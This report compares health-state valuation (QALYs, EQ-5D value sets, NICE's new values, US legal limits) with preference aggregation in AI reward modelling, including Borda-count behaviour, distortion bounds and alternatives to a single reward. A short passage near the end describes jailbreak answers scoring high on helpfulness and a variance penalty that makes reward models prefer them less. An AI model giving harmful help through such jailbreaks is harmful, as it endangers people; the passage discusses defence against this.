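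Many people in health states valued as worse than dead do not seem to find their lives worthless. In *People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value set*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115 in states that the older UK set values below 0, the value for being dead. About 45% of them said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. The researchers did not ask whether they would rather be dead. Since unhappy people may still want to live, the share who valued their lives could well be higher than 45%.

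One objection to Schneider's argument is that the public's preferences should guide public spending. He replies that respondents were thinking about their own lives, and that someone who would rather die than be confined to bed has not agreed that bedridden people should go without life-extending treatment. If some respondents did want that, he thinks society should ignore the preference, as it would ignore a racist one. Another objection is that patients are content only because they have adapted. He replies that it would be absurd to tell people who value their lives that they would be better off dead. He accepts that officials would probably override the numbers in an obvious case, such as feeding tubes for severely ill children, but they can't correct for a negative value hidden in an average.

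A harder problem is that negative values can also help very ill people. In the older UK set, moving someone from the worst state to full health for a year gains 1.59 QALYs. With a floor of 0, the gain would be 1, and relieving someone's suffering enough to raise their value from −0.5 to −0.1 would add no QALYs. Schneider acknowledges that his argument may not apply to treatments that mainly improve quality of life, but many treatments affect both quality and length. A floor of 0 also gives weak protection, because if Claire's value were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the treatment would fail again even with Alice at 0.

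The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, includes among several alternatives to the standard QALY a measure that counts every added year of life equally, whatever the person's health. PIPC objects that this solves only part of the problem, because improvements in quality of life would still count for too little.

The position of 0 also depends on how researchers ask the question. In the choice experiment *Does context matter?*, 12.2% of states were worse than dead for UK respondents when the questions gave no context. The share rose to 24.6% when respondents imagined having three months to live with limited support. In *A new method for valuing health*, 18 of 76 respondents never preferred immediate death to any state they saw. The wording of a survey, or the mix of people who answer it, could therefore determine whether more years for Alice count as a gain or a loss.

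### Legal limits in the United States

US law restricts how federal programmes use QALYs but does not ban researchers from calculating them. The Affordable Care Act (quoted in PIPC, 2023) bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The ban also covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability.

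A federal regulation, *Value assessment methods* (2024), applies more widely, to organisations that receive federal health funding. It bars them from denying people equal access to care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. This targets the kind of calculation in Schneider's example, but its wording does not cover values used only to measure improvements in health.

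Some members of Congress want a broader ban. The House of Representatives passed a bill in February 2024 (Axios, *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments*, 2024). The vote followed party lines, and a leading Democrat complained that the bill was a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine cuts in drug prices (Pink Sheet, *QALY Bill Clears House But Its Vague Ban Against 'Similar Measures'*). The bill did not become law. A successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, would stop all federal health programmes, and state programmes with federal funding, from using prices based on QALYs. As of June 2026, it had not advanced since the House referred it to committees a year earlier.

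QALYs could still affect Medicare indirectly. According to Mondaq, the agency that runs Medicare proposed in December 2025 to tie some drug rebates to prices in other countries. The USC Schaeffer Center's *GUARD Model Comment Letter* (2026) objects that many of these countries use QALYs in their decisions, so their prices may reflect the values that US law keeps out of Medicare's thresholds.

### Judging for oneself, for everyone or for a child

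Schneider's point about what respondents meant also applies to values above 0. In a TTO question, respondents say what they would give up for their own health, while a health service has to choose between people.

End-of-life care in the UK shows that how people value their own health can differ from how they think the health service should treat patients. OHE expects the new value set to favour treatments that extend life over those that improve its quality. But when researchers ask people how the health service should treat patients near the end of life, many would put better quality ahead of more time. A person can consistently hold both views, because they may be unwilling to give up a year of their own life to avoid moderate pain and still think the health service should make dying patients comfortable before it pays for a few extra weeks.

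In the person trade-off, respondents directly judge outcomes for other people. Suppose a respondent thinks curing 400 people of a condition is as good as saving 100 others from death and returning them to full health. Each cure is then worth a quarter of a life saved, so the condition has a value of 0.75. Schneider likes this method because it is closer to the decision the values inform. However, it combines how bad a condition is with what the respondent considers fair. If a respondent thinks no number of cures could justify letting someone die, their answer would imply a value of 1, even for a condition they consider terrible. The UK system keeps these judgements more separate by applying severity weights after the health states have been valued.

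An average may be unnecessary for decisions about one patient's care. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput, 2026) adapts the personal value set method so that patients can use their own values in a consultation. This avoids the conflict between Alice's view of her life and the public's, but a health service can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between Alice and somebody else.

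Children's health is also hard to value, because young children cannot do the valuation tasks. Adults have to answer for them, imagining a child, themselves as a child, or their own adult life. Powell, Rowen and colleagues (2021), in *Valuing child and adolescent health*, tried four versions of the tasks with 30 UK adults, who imagined themselves now, another adult, a ten-year-old child and themselves at ten. They were least willing to give up years of another child's life.

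Powell and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which adults gave health states lower values for a child than for themselves on a rating scale, but higher values in a TTO. Adults may think that illness is worse for a child and still refuse to shorten the child's life to avoid it. This reluctance can make treating children look less valuable. If adults would give up three of their own next ten years to avoid a state but only one of a child's, its value is 0.7 for an adult and 0.9 for a child. Curing a child would then gain only a third as many QALYs a year as curing an adult.

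Participants found it most acceptable to answer as themselves. Different people pictured different children. Because parents may answer differently, Powell and colleagues recommend matching the proportion of parents in the sample to that in the population. OHE says UK analysts have long applied the older value set for adults to the children's questionnaire, despite evidence that this is inappropriate. Researchers are now working on a UK value set for children.

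### Users, citizens and third parties in AI feedback

People who judge AI answers can also take different standpoints, though this comparison with health valuation is the report's own. Suppose a man asks an AI system to write a letter persuading his elderly mother to sell her house. As a user, he may prefer the most persuasive letter, but as a citizen he may want AI systems to avoid pressuring old people, since he will be old one day. The letter affects his mother most, but nobody asks her to rate it.

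PRISM's participants rated answers in their own conversations, which makes them somewhat like patients valuing their own health. A hired annotator who compares answers to someone else's medical question has to imagine that person's situation. Like a healthy respondent imagining an illness, the annotator may concentrate on easily noticed features, such as tone and length, and overlook whether the advice would work. The people who voted on Anthropic's principles were closer to citizens, because they were choosing rules for a system that others would use too.

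Users know more about their own needs, but they often don't have that knowledge yet when they rate an answer. The man will learn only later whether the letter damaged his relationship with his mother. Ratings collected after a month would reflect more experience, but they could also reflect adaptation. A user who has stopped asking for things the system does badly may give it high marks because they now expect less.

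Developers could use the veil of ignorance to bring in third parties, by asking people how a system should handle requests for such letters if they didn't know whether they would be the sender or the recipient. Respondents would need to know what both positions are like, so it would help to include people who have received such a letter. Health economics has a limited precedent for counting third parties. According to OHE, NICE allows an evaluation to include substantial effects on unpaid carers.

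Training a separate reward for each user would not solve this problem. A personal value set suits a patient's own care because the patient lives with most of the consequences, but the man's personal reward would leave out his mother. Schneider's argument also applies to preferences about other people. If annotators dislike a group and mark down answers that help its members, a reward averaged over their choices could penalize helping that group. A developer who wants to exclude such preferences has to identify them before averaging, and should publish the rule used to identify them.

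Developers could find out how much the standpoint matters by showing annotators a pair of answers and asking which they would want for themselves and which the system should give to everyone who sends that request. If the choices often differ, a reward trained on only one question cannot represent both kinds of judgement.

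## Theory of aggregation: means, medians, majorities and reward models

Once researchers have decided whom to ask, and from which standpoint, they still have to combine answers that disagree. Nearly every value set uses the arithmetic mean. *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences* (Devlin, Shah and Buckingham, 2017) reports surprise at finding almost nothing written to justify this choice.

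### What the mean assumes

The mean has practical advantages. Multiplying it by the number of people gives the total, which matters to anyone who wants a health service to do the most good overall. The average of people's gains also equals the gain in the average, so analysts can add and subtract QALYs. And the mean uses all the information in a time trade-off (TTO) answer, including how much the respondent would give up.

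Taking the mean of respondents' values requires strengths of preference to be comparable between people. If one respondent values state A 0.4 lower than state B, and four respondents value A 0.1 higher than B, the two states have the same mean value. A time trade-off interview can't show that these differences should cancel out, because each respondent only weighs years of their own life against each other. The comparison between people comes from anchoring full health at 1 and dead at 0 for every respondent, which makes a healthy year count the same whoever lives it.

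That is a reasonable rule for a public health service, but it is a moral choice, not a measurement. It can also give strange results. For example, the worst state had a value of −9.42 in one respondent's personal value set.

Schneider (2021) raises another doubt in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*. A utilitarian would have grounds for maximising the sum of patients' values for their own health, but a value set applies the public's average to patients who may see their health differently. The total number of QALYs is therefore not the total of anybody's welfare. Many health economists accept this and treat health as something society values for its own sake, a position called extra-welfarism. Devlin and colleagues, like Schneider, conclude that extra-welfarism gives no reason to prefer the mean to other averages.

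### How 735 people valued extreme pain

In the UK survey behind the older value set, 735 people valued state 11131, which means extreme pain and no other problem on the three-level questionnaire. Schneider compared three types of average of their answers. Devlin and colleagues give the same three types of average for a state on the newer questionnaire.

| | 11131 (three levels) | 32442 (five levels) |
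|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 735 | 443 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Median | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Most common value | 1 | 1 |

For health state 11131, 58% of respondents gave a value above the mean, because a minority gave very negative values that pulled the mean down. If a treatment cured this state for £20,000 a year, its ICER would be about £26,300 using the mean and £35,100 using the median, and the second figure is just over NICE's upper limit.

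The most common value is a poor summary of people's answers, because people round so heavily that it is usually 1, 0 or −1, whatever the health state. For state 11131 it was 1, but only 72 people gave that value and the other 90% gave a lower one.

The median looks more democratic than the mean. Of the 735 people, 49.5% wanted a higher value for 11131 than the median and 48.3% wanted a lower one, so neither side had a majority. But medians can miss small losses of health. In the study that included 32442, states 21111, 11121 and 11112 all had a median of 1, the same as full health. A value set built from these medians would give no QALYs for curing slight pain.

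Because the mean is sensitive to extreme answers, using it is partly a decision about how much influence one person should have. Devlin and colleagues describe respondents who would not accept a very poor health state however many extra healthy years they got in return. Their answers imply a value of minus infinity, and one such answer would leave the mean undefined. The composite TTO limits each person's influence by giving everyone the same number of years to trade, which sets the lowest possible value at −1. Analysts restore some of that influence when they use a Tobit model to estimate values below −1.

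Devlin and colleagues found no clear ethical basis for any of the three averages. A vote can't settle the matter either, because people would first have to agree on a rule for counting the votes. Devlin and colleagues recommend that economists publish several value sets, built with different averages, and leave the choice to the decision-makers who are accountable for it.

### Three people and two health states

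Schneider constructed a case in which the median contradicts the majority. Three people value two health states, h1 and h2:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| h2 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Persons 1 and 2 prefer h1, so h1 would win a vote. Yet h2 has the higher median, and also the higher mean. (Schneider gives the medians; the means are this report's arithmetic.)

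Now suppose the three people choose between the states as annotators choose between AI answers, each picking the one they value more. State h1 gets two thirds of the choices, so the Bradley–Terry reward that fits them best puts h1 ahead by

ln((2/3) / (1/3)) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

This last step is the report's own. From the same three people's preferences, a researcher who averages their values ranks h2 first, while a developer who fits a reward to their choices ranks h1 first.

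Using a different average would not remove the conflict. Sorted from lowest to highest, the values of h2 are 0.44, 0.83 and 0.98, and those of h1 are 0.34, 0.65 and 0.94. Each value of h2 is higher than the corresponding value of h1, so h2 ranks higher under any sensible rule that depends only on the values, not on who gave them. State h1 ranks higher only if the rule counts how many people prefer each state and ignores by how much.

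The case for h2 therefore depends on comparing how much a healthy year matters to different people. Person 3 prefers h2 by 0.64, while the other two prefer h1 by 0.21 and 0.11, or 0.32 together. If a healthy year mattered less than half as much to Person 3 as to the others, h1 would have the higher total. The fitted reward favors h1 but ignores strength of preference. If Person 3 valued h1 at 0.97 instead of 0.34, the mean for h1 would rise from 0.64 to 0.85, but the fitted reward would still put h1 ahead by exactly ln 2.

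### Voting on treatments

Schneider's own proposal is to decide by majority which treatments to fund. Analysts would calculate a treatment's QALYs, and then its ICER, separately with each respondent's values. Each ICER within the threshold would count as a vote in favour, and the health service would fund the treatment if it had a majority.

Suppose a treatment moves patients from h2 to h1 for £2,000 a year, and the threshold is £30,000 per QALY. The ICER is about £9,500 with Person 1's values and £18,200 with Person 2's, so both vote for it. By Person 3's values, each patient loses 0.64 QALYs a year. The treatment wins the majority vote, even though patients lose about 0.11 QALYs a year when the three people's values are averaged.

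Schneider acknowledges that, under this scheme, tiny benefits to a small majority can outweigh any loss to a large minority. The scheme would also need every respondent's values for every relevant state. The standard interview does not provide these, but the personal value sets that Schneider and colleagues later built would. The scheme's main attraction is openness. A health service could report that 54% of the public's value sets supported a decision, which most people would find easier to understand than an average of 0.24.

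### Judging a policy by a quantile

*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Health Policy?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) proposes choosing policies by a quantile of people's welfare. The 0.25 quantile is the welfare level that separates the lowest quarter of people from the rest, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. A planner who chooses a lower quantile shows more concern about inequality. At the extreme, the planner considers only the worst-off person, as Rawls argued.

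A quantile depends only on the order of people's values, so the planner doesn't need to know how far apart they are. But the values must be on a common scale before they can be ordered, and that also requires the anchors. Manski and Mullahy assign everyone a value of d for d years in full health followed by death. If someone prefers six healthy years to ten years in a certain state, but prefers those ten years to five healthy ones, their value for the ten years is between 5 and 6.

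Suppose 45% of people value the ten years at less than four healthy years, and 55% at less than five. The median is then between four and five healthy years. People who would rather be dead simply count as below zero, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how negative their values are.

Manski and Mullahy tried the method on a million simulated people. Because each answer gives only a range, they calculated upper and lower limits for the mean and the median. The two ranges overlapped for every state they reported except full health, where the median was 10 QALYs but early deaths lowered the mean to 7.62. The overlap is weak evidence that the choice between mean and median rarely matters. No simulated value was below −0.4, so the data lacked the very negative answers that separate the mean from the median for extreme pain.

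### Reward fitting as a Borda count

With more than two options, fitting a reward is not the same as taking a majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to each response in the set, averaged over the set, with the comparison to itself counted as a 50–50 tie.

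The result needs four assumptions:

- the developer knows the true share of people who prefer A to B, for every pair of responses;
- the data cover all pairs evenly;
- each response can receive any score, whatever the scores of the others;
- a best-fitting set of finite scores exists.

Under these assumptions, A has a higher fitted reward than B exactly when A has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the developer raises A's score slightly, the total penalty changes in proportion to the gap between A's predicted and actual share of wins. At the best fit no small change can help, so that gap is zero:

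average over all responses Z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(Z)))) = Borda count of A

The left side is the same increasing function of r(A) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher reward.

Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
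|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.53 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.32 | −0.99 |

Most annotators rank A first, and A beats each of the others in a direct comparison, but B has the highest reward. This result has some merit, since nobody ranks B last and 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, but they give the classic criticism that it rewards bland options over ones that some people love and others dislike.

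C decides the outcome, even though no annotator prefers it to B. With only A and B in the data, A would lead by ln(55/45), or 0.20. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies can change the rewards of other responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but this requires a definition of closeness.

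A small step in preparing the data can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. The method then ranks responses by pairwise wins (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that choices like these amount to a voting rule even when designers mean to stay neutral.

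Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55 who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.47 and A comes first. In a TTO survey, a respondent could similarly move the mean by exaggerating.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also compared reward fitting with regression on stated utilities, which is closer to how health economists treat TTO answers. The regression recovers the mean when people differ, but fitting a reward to comparisons generally does not. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose (with numbers added here) that 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it brings an average gain of 1.2 points, but the fitted reward for showing it is ln 4, or 1.39, lower than for leaving it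 out.

### A reward that contradicts everyone

Two common standards for a voting rule are Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one option to another, the final ranking must place the first above the second. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking matches the majority's preference on every pair, the rule must return it. In the example with A, B and C, the fitted reward violates pairwise majority consistency, because it puts B first even though the ranking A, B, C matches the majority on all three pairs.

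A Borda count always respects unanimous preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this guarantee can fail when the reward has to generalize. They studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add the results, much as a value set adds up amounts for health problems. With linear rewards, Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide range of similar methods fail both standards for some sets of responses and people, even if every person ranks every response.

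This example uses numbers chosen to illustrate their construction. Response D has features (2, 1), E has (1, 1) and F has (0, 0). Each has a near-copy: D′ at (1.99, 1), E′ at (0.99, 1) and F′ at (−0.01, 0.005). Sixty percent of annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 3, so they rank D and E far above F. The other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0, so they rank F above E and D. Both groups slightly prefer F′ to F, the 60% group because F′ has more of the second feature and the 40% group because it has less of the first.

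The best-fitting weights are close to 0.27 and 0. They give F a reward of 0 and F′ a reward of about −0.003, so F ranks higher even though all the annotators prefer F′. Most of the penalty comes from comparisons between responses that are far apart, so the weights are a compromise on those comparisons. They reward the first feature and ignore the second, which leaves out both groups' reasons for preferring F′.

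The error in this example is tiny, and the theorem proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Real reward models learn their features instead of using a fixed list, although Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer models. The theorem is also relevant to health valuation, because analysts fit discrete choices between health states with the same kind of additive formula. Their usual check on logical order covers only pairs in which one state is at least as good on every dimension, so it would miss a model that reversed a unanimous preference between, say, slight pain and slight anxiety.

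Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both standards. It considers the responses that some linear reward could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and puts first the one that wins the most pairwise majority contests. It then fills the other places in the same way. The rule produces only a ranking, so it discards even the limited information about strength of preference that vote shares contain. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more recent method, which learns a linear reward that breaks the two standards less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does, on both artificial and real preference data.

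### How much welfare comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far a model trained on comparisons can fall short of what is best for its users on average. It assumes each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula, in which k times the difference in utility replaces the difference in reward.

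The higher k is, the more predictably people choose the response they prefer. Distortion measures the loss as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where that ratio is largest.

If each user makes one comparison, then even with unlimited users every possible method has a distortion of at least

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

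At k = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some population even the best method would achieve less than 40% of the possible average. The loss arises because when people choose predictably, a slight preference produces the same vote as an intense one. As k approaches 0, the formula approaches 1, which means no loss. People with a low k choose almost at random, but their chance of picking A rises nearly in proportion to how much they prefer it, so the share of votes across many people reflects the average strength of preference.

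For example, at k = 5, suppose 10% of users prefer A as strongly as the scale allows and the other 90% prefer B by 0.044. The votes split evenly, although A's average utility is 0.06 higher. Swapping A and B gives another population whose votes split evenly, but in which B has the higher average utility. No method could distinguish the two populations using only these votes.

Standard reward fitting can lose more than the unavoidable minimum. With no limit on how far the trained model may drift from its starting point, the distortion is at least about k for large k, which is twice the minimum, and grows no faster than k squared. Developers normally impose such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with k. These are worst cases for a single prompt, so they don't predict the loss for a typical population.

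In health economics, Devlin and colleagues warn that analysts of discrete choice experiments read an even split as a weak preference when it may reflect two groups with strong and opposite views.

Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, a developer can work out how preferences vary across a population if each person makes two comparisons, but not if each makes only one. The developer could then optimise the average or give more weight to people who fare badly. This method works only if the data show which comparisons came from the same person.

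### The missing anchor

Gölz and colleagues had to assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 to define an average. The comparisons provide no evidence for that assumption. A fitted reward has no natural zero and no unit that is shared between people.

Suppose two annotators judge the same pair of answers many times. One picks A 90% of the time and the other 60%, so rewards fitted separately to each annotator would put A ahead by 2.2 and 0.4 points. The first annotator may care more about the difference, or may just be more attentive or always choose the longer answer. These rewards measure how consistently a person chooses, not how much the choice matters to them. Averaging them would give the more consistent annotator over five times as much influence on this pair as the other.

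Discrete choices between health states have the same defect, and health economists correct it with outside reference points such as being dead or a year in full health. Doing the same for AI answers would require two reference points that mean roughly the same to every annotator. A refusal to answer would be a poor zero, because it matters little to someone who is idly curious and a great deal to someone who needs urgent medical advice. Money, which Whitfill and Slocum used, gives a natural zero and a common unit, but a dollar is worth more to a poor annotator than to a rich one.

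A developer who picks an anchor is therefore also deciding whose preferences count for more. Health economists make the same kind of decision when they treat everyone's healthy year as equal, but they state this assumption, so a critic can dispute it. A developer who averages fitted rewards makes a similar assumption implicitly.

### Rules that preserve disagreement

Some disagreements do not fit any single reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Three annotators with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern. To match these shares, the first response would have to score ln 2 higher than the second, the second ln 2 higher than the third,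 and the third ln 2 higher than the first, but these three differences must add up to zero. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

A more detailed reward model can expose more of these cycles, because it distinguishes responses that a cruder model treats as identical. In experiments on three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the best overall fit at an intermediate level of detail. Mean TTO values can't form a cycle, because they are numbers and can always be ordered.

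Several alternatives to a single reward avoid forcing such disagreements into one ranking. One of them, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model so that, on average, people prefer no other model's answers to its own. For the cycle, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for large k. But it does little for minorities when there is a clear majority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without a limit on drift, both this method and standard reward fitting always choose the more popular of two answers, even if its lead is tiny.

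Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, in which the model gives each group's favourite answer at a rate tied to the group's size. Comparisons limit how large each group can be, though they don't reveal the sizes directly. In the example with A, B and C, at most 55% of people can rank A first, because only 55% prefer it to B. Likewise, at most 45% rank B first and nobody ranks C first, so the shares must be exactly 55% and 45%. Usually the data allow a range of sizes, and the method guarantees only a weaker form of proportionality. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

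Max-min methods instead maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group, which resembles choosing policies by the lowest quantile. They generally require data on which group each annotator belongs to. They also require an anchor, because identifying the worst-off group requires a common scale.

Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise-calibrated rewards, a small set of reward models whose weighted rankings match the observed share of people preferring each option in a pair. For A, B and C, a model with a weight of 55% would rank them A, B, C, and one with a weight of 45% would rank them B, C, A. The method requires no group labels or anchor.

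Applied to the same 100 annotators, the rules give these results:

| Rule | What the model answers |
|---|---|
| Standard reward fitting | B |
| Majority verdict on each pair, then reward fitting | A |
| Nash learning | A |
| Perfect proportionality | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| Max-min, if a group's ranking measures its satisfaction | B |
| Pairwise-calibrated rewards | Depends on how the developer uses the two rewards |

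Proportionality suits questions of taste better than questions of safety. If 5% of annotators like an answer that explains how to hurt someone, few people would want the model to give that answer 5% of the time. Pairwise-calibrated rewards do not require this, because the developer can show users several answers, match each user to one of the rewards or choose between the rewards at random. But the annotators' comparisons do not determine which of these options to use.

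Siththaranjan and colleagues take a more cautious approach, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, and the resulting answers tend to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Penalising responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer these answers. The penalty would also count against a harmless joke that half the annotators love and half dislike.

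## Impact studies: what happens when the numbers drive decisions

The choice of average and the position of zero matter in practice only if they change decisions. NICE's switch to the new value set makes it possible to test this, because the economic models behind its earlier decisions still exist. Biz and colleagues re-ran the models for 39 of those decisions, from 37 medicine appraisals published between 2016 and August 2024. They replaced the old health values with the new ones and changed nothing else.

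The models contained average values for groups of patients on the old scale, not the patients' own answers. Biz and colleagues converted these averages with a statistical model based on 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire. The results therefore reflect changes both in how people answer when they have five levels to choose from and in how the public values those answers.

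| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALY gain | Median change in ICER | ICERs that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% | None |
| Non-cancer, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% | 4 |
| Non-cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% | All 11 |

A medicine counted as extending life if the model gave patients even one extra day.

### Why added years gained and better health lost

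The worst state has nearly the same value in both sets, but the average values of real groups of patients rose, and low values rose more than high ones. Suppose that a group of patients has an average value of 0.50 without treatment and 0.70 with it on the old scale, and that these become 0.65 and 0.78 on the new one. (These values are invented, but they produce changes close to the medians above.)

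| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| One year of better health, for £4,000 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 QALYs | 0.78 − 0.65 = 0.13 QALYs |
| ICER | £20,000 | £30,800 |
| Two added years in the better state, for £42,000 | 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 QALYs | 2 × 0.78 = 1.56 QALYs |
| ICER | £30,000 | £26,900 |

The value of a health improvement is the difference between the values of the health states before and after it. That difference shrank because the value of the worse state rose more than the value of the better one. An added year of life counts at the full value of the state it is lived in, so its value rose by as much as that state's.

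Many treatments both improve quality of life and extend it. With these values, each year that the patient would have lived anyway brings 0.07 fewer QALYs than before, and each added year brings 0.08 more. If a patient would have lived four years without treatment, the treatment must add more than three and a half years to gain more QALYs under the new values than under the old ones. This explains why the non-cancer medicines that extend life had mixed results.

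One sentence in the paper contradicts this mechanism by stating that QALY gains rose, in all but one case, when the ratio of QALYs gained to years of life gained was above 1. An added year can bring at most one QALY, so a ratio above 1 means that much of the gain came from better health, which the new values count for less. In the example, the gain shrinks whenever the ratio is above 0.93, so the ratio in the paper is probably inverted.

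The old value set rewarded small improvements partly because of gaps between its values. It had no value between 0.883 and 1, so curing a patient's last mild problem always gained at least 0.117 QALYs a year. OHE notes that the new values are closest together for mild to moderate problems, which most trial patients have.

### How far to trust the largest figure

The ICER rose in all 11 decisions on medicines that improved health without extending life, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain. NICE cautions that the 59% figure comes from only 11 ICERs, for conditions such as migraine, psoriasis, alopecia and ulcerative colitis, and that no sample could represent every way a medicine improves people's lives. A treatment for depression might do better, since the new value set gives anxiety/depression more weight.

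The percentages also don't show how many recommendations would have changed. A new value set doesn't change costs, so a 37% fall in QALYs raises the ICER by 59% whatever the medicine costs. Whether the new ICER is too high depends on the price the health service pays, which is often confidential. Biz and colleagues also ran their models with those prices, but could report only that the general pattern was the same.

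NICE does not expect much harm to patients' access, because a small price cut can reduce the ICER a lot. This is true if the new medicine costs only slightly more than the treatment it replaces. For example, if the two cost £5,400 and £5,000 a year, the ICER depends on the £400 difference. Cutting that difference by 37%, to make up for the lost QALYs, lowers the new medicine's price by £148, or less than 3%. But if the older treatment costs almost nothing, the company has to cut the new medicine's price by nearly 37%. NICE bases its expectation on confidential commercial data, so outsiders can't check which case is more common.

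The drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, ran its own study of 71 appraisals. According to Lamb, it found the same general pattern and concluded that patients could lose access to some medicines or have it restricted. His article gives no figures. The ABPI has an interest in the result, since its members sell the medicines and would benefit from the "additional mitigations" it wants if access suffers. But its members also sell the cancer medicines that gain, and a larger sample with the same pattern is still useful evidence about the direction of the effect.

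Cancer medicines make up 56% of NICE's recent medicine appraisals, and non-cancer medicines that do not extend life make up about 20%. But about nine in ten NICE guidelines concern conditions other than cancer. NICE sees no reason to expect a different effect in guidelines, but nobody has measured it. If many of those guidelines cover treatments that improve health without extending life, the losses could be more common there.

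### Who may lose

UK equality law requires NICE to consider how a change affects people with protected characteristics such as disability, sex and ethnicity. For this assessment, *Modular update* (2026), NICE staff searched 214 recent appraisals to find medicines that did not extend life. Adding those from the study by Biz and colleagues brought the total to 39.

Several of these medicines treat conditions that can count as disabilities, including multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis. Endometriosis, migraine and multiple sclerosis are more common in women, and Parkinson's disease mainly affects people over 65. Hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, is more common in people of African-Caribbean background. Some disabled people are likely to gain, including those with cancer, pulmonary fibrosis or lupus nephritis.

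NICE accepts that the change could amount to indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage. UK law permits this if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. NICE considers the risk justified because the new values are more accurate and apply to every condition alike. But indirect discrimination always involves a rule that applies equally, so the justification depends on accuracy. The better interviews and independent checks support the claim that the new values are more accurate, but there is no direct measure of the public's true preferences to compare them with.

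NICE's mitigations rely mostly on powers that its committees already had. NICE will brief and train committee members about the groups that may lose out. If robust evidence shows that a treatment substantially affects health inequalities, a committee can be flexible about the ICER it accepts. A committee can also accept a different quality-of-life measure if published research shows that the EQ-5D misses key aspects of a condition and responds poorly to changes in it. This option would not help patients whose problems the EQ-5D describes well but whose improvement now counts for less.

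### What stands between a value and a decision

Committee discretion is one limit on how far the numbers drive decisions. NICE tells committees in its manual that once an ICER passes a certain point, they should consider how certain the estimate is, which benefits the QALYs leave out and how the treatment affects health inequalities. That point is £20,000 in the version quoted in the equality assessment, but NICE has since raised its threshold range to £25,000–£35,000.

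The higher threshold offsets only part of the change. A medicine whose ICER rises by 58.8% stays under £35,000 only if its old ICER was below about £22,000. Because the two changes overlap, the value set's own effect will also be hard to measure. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, describes early ABPI data suggesting that the higher threshold has improved access to new medicines. NICE plans to apply the new values only to evaluations that start after it adopts them in August, so few of the decisions made by November can have used them.

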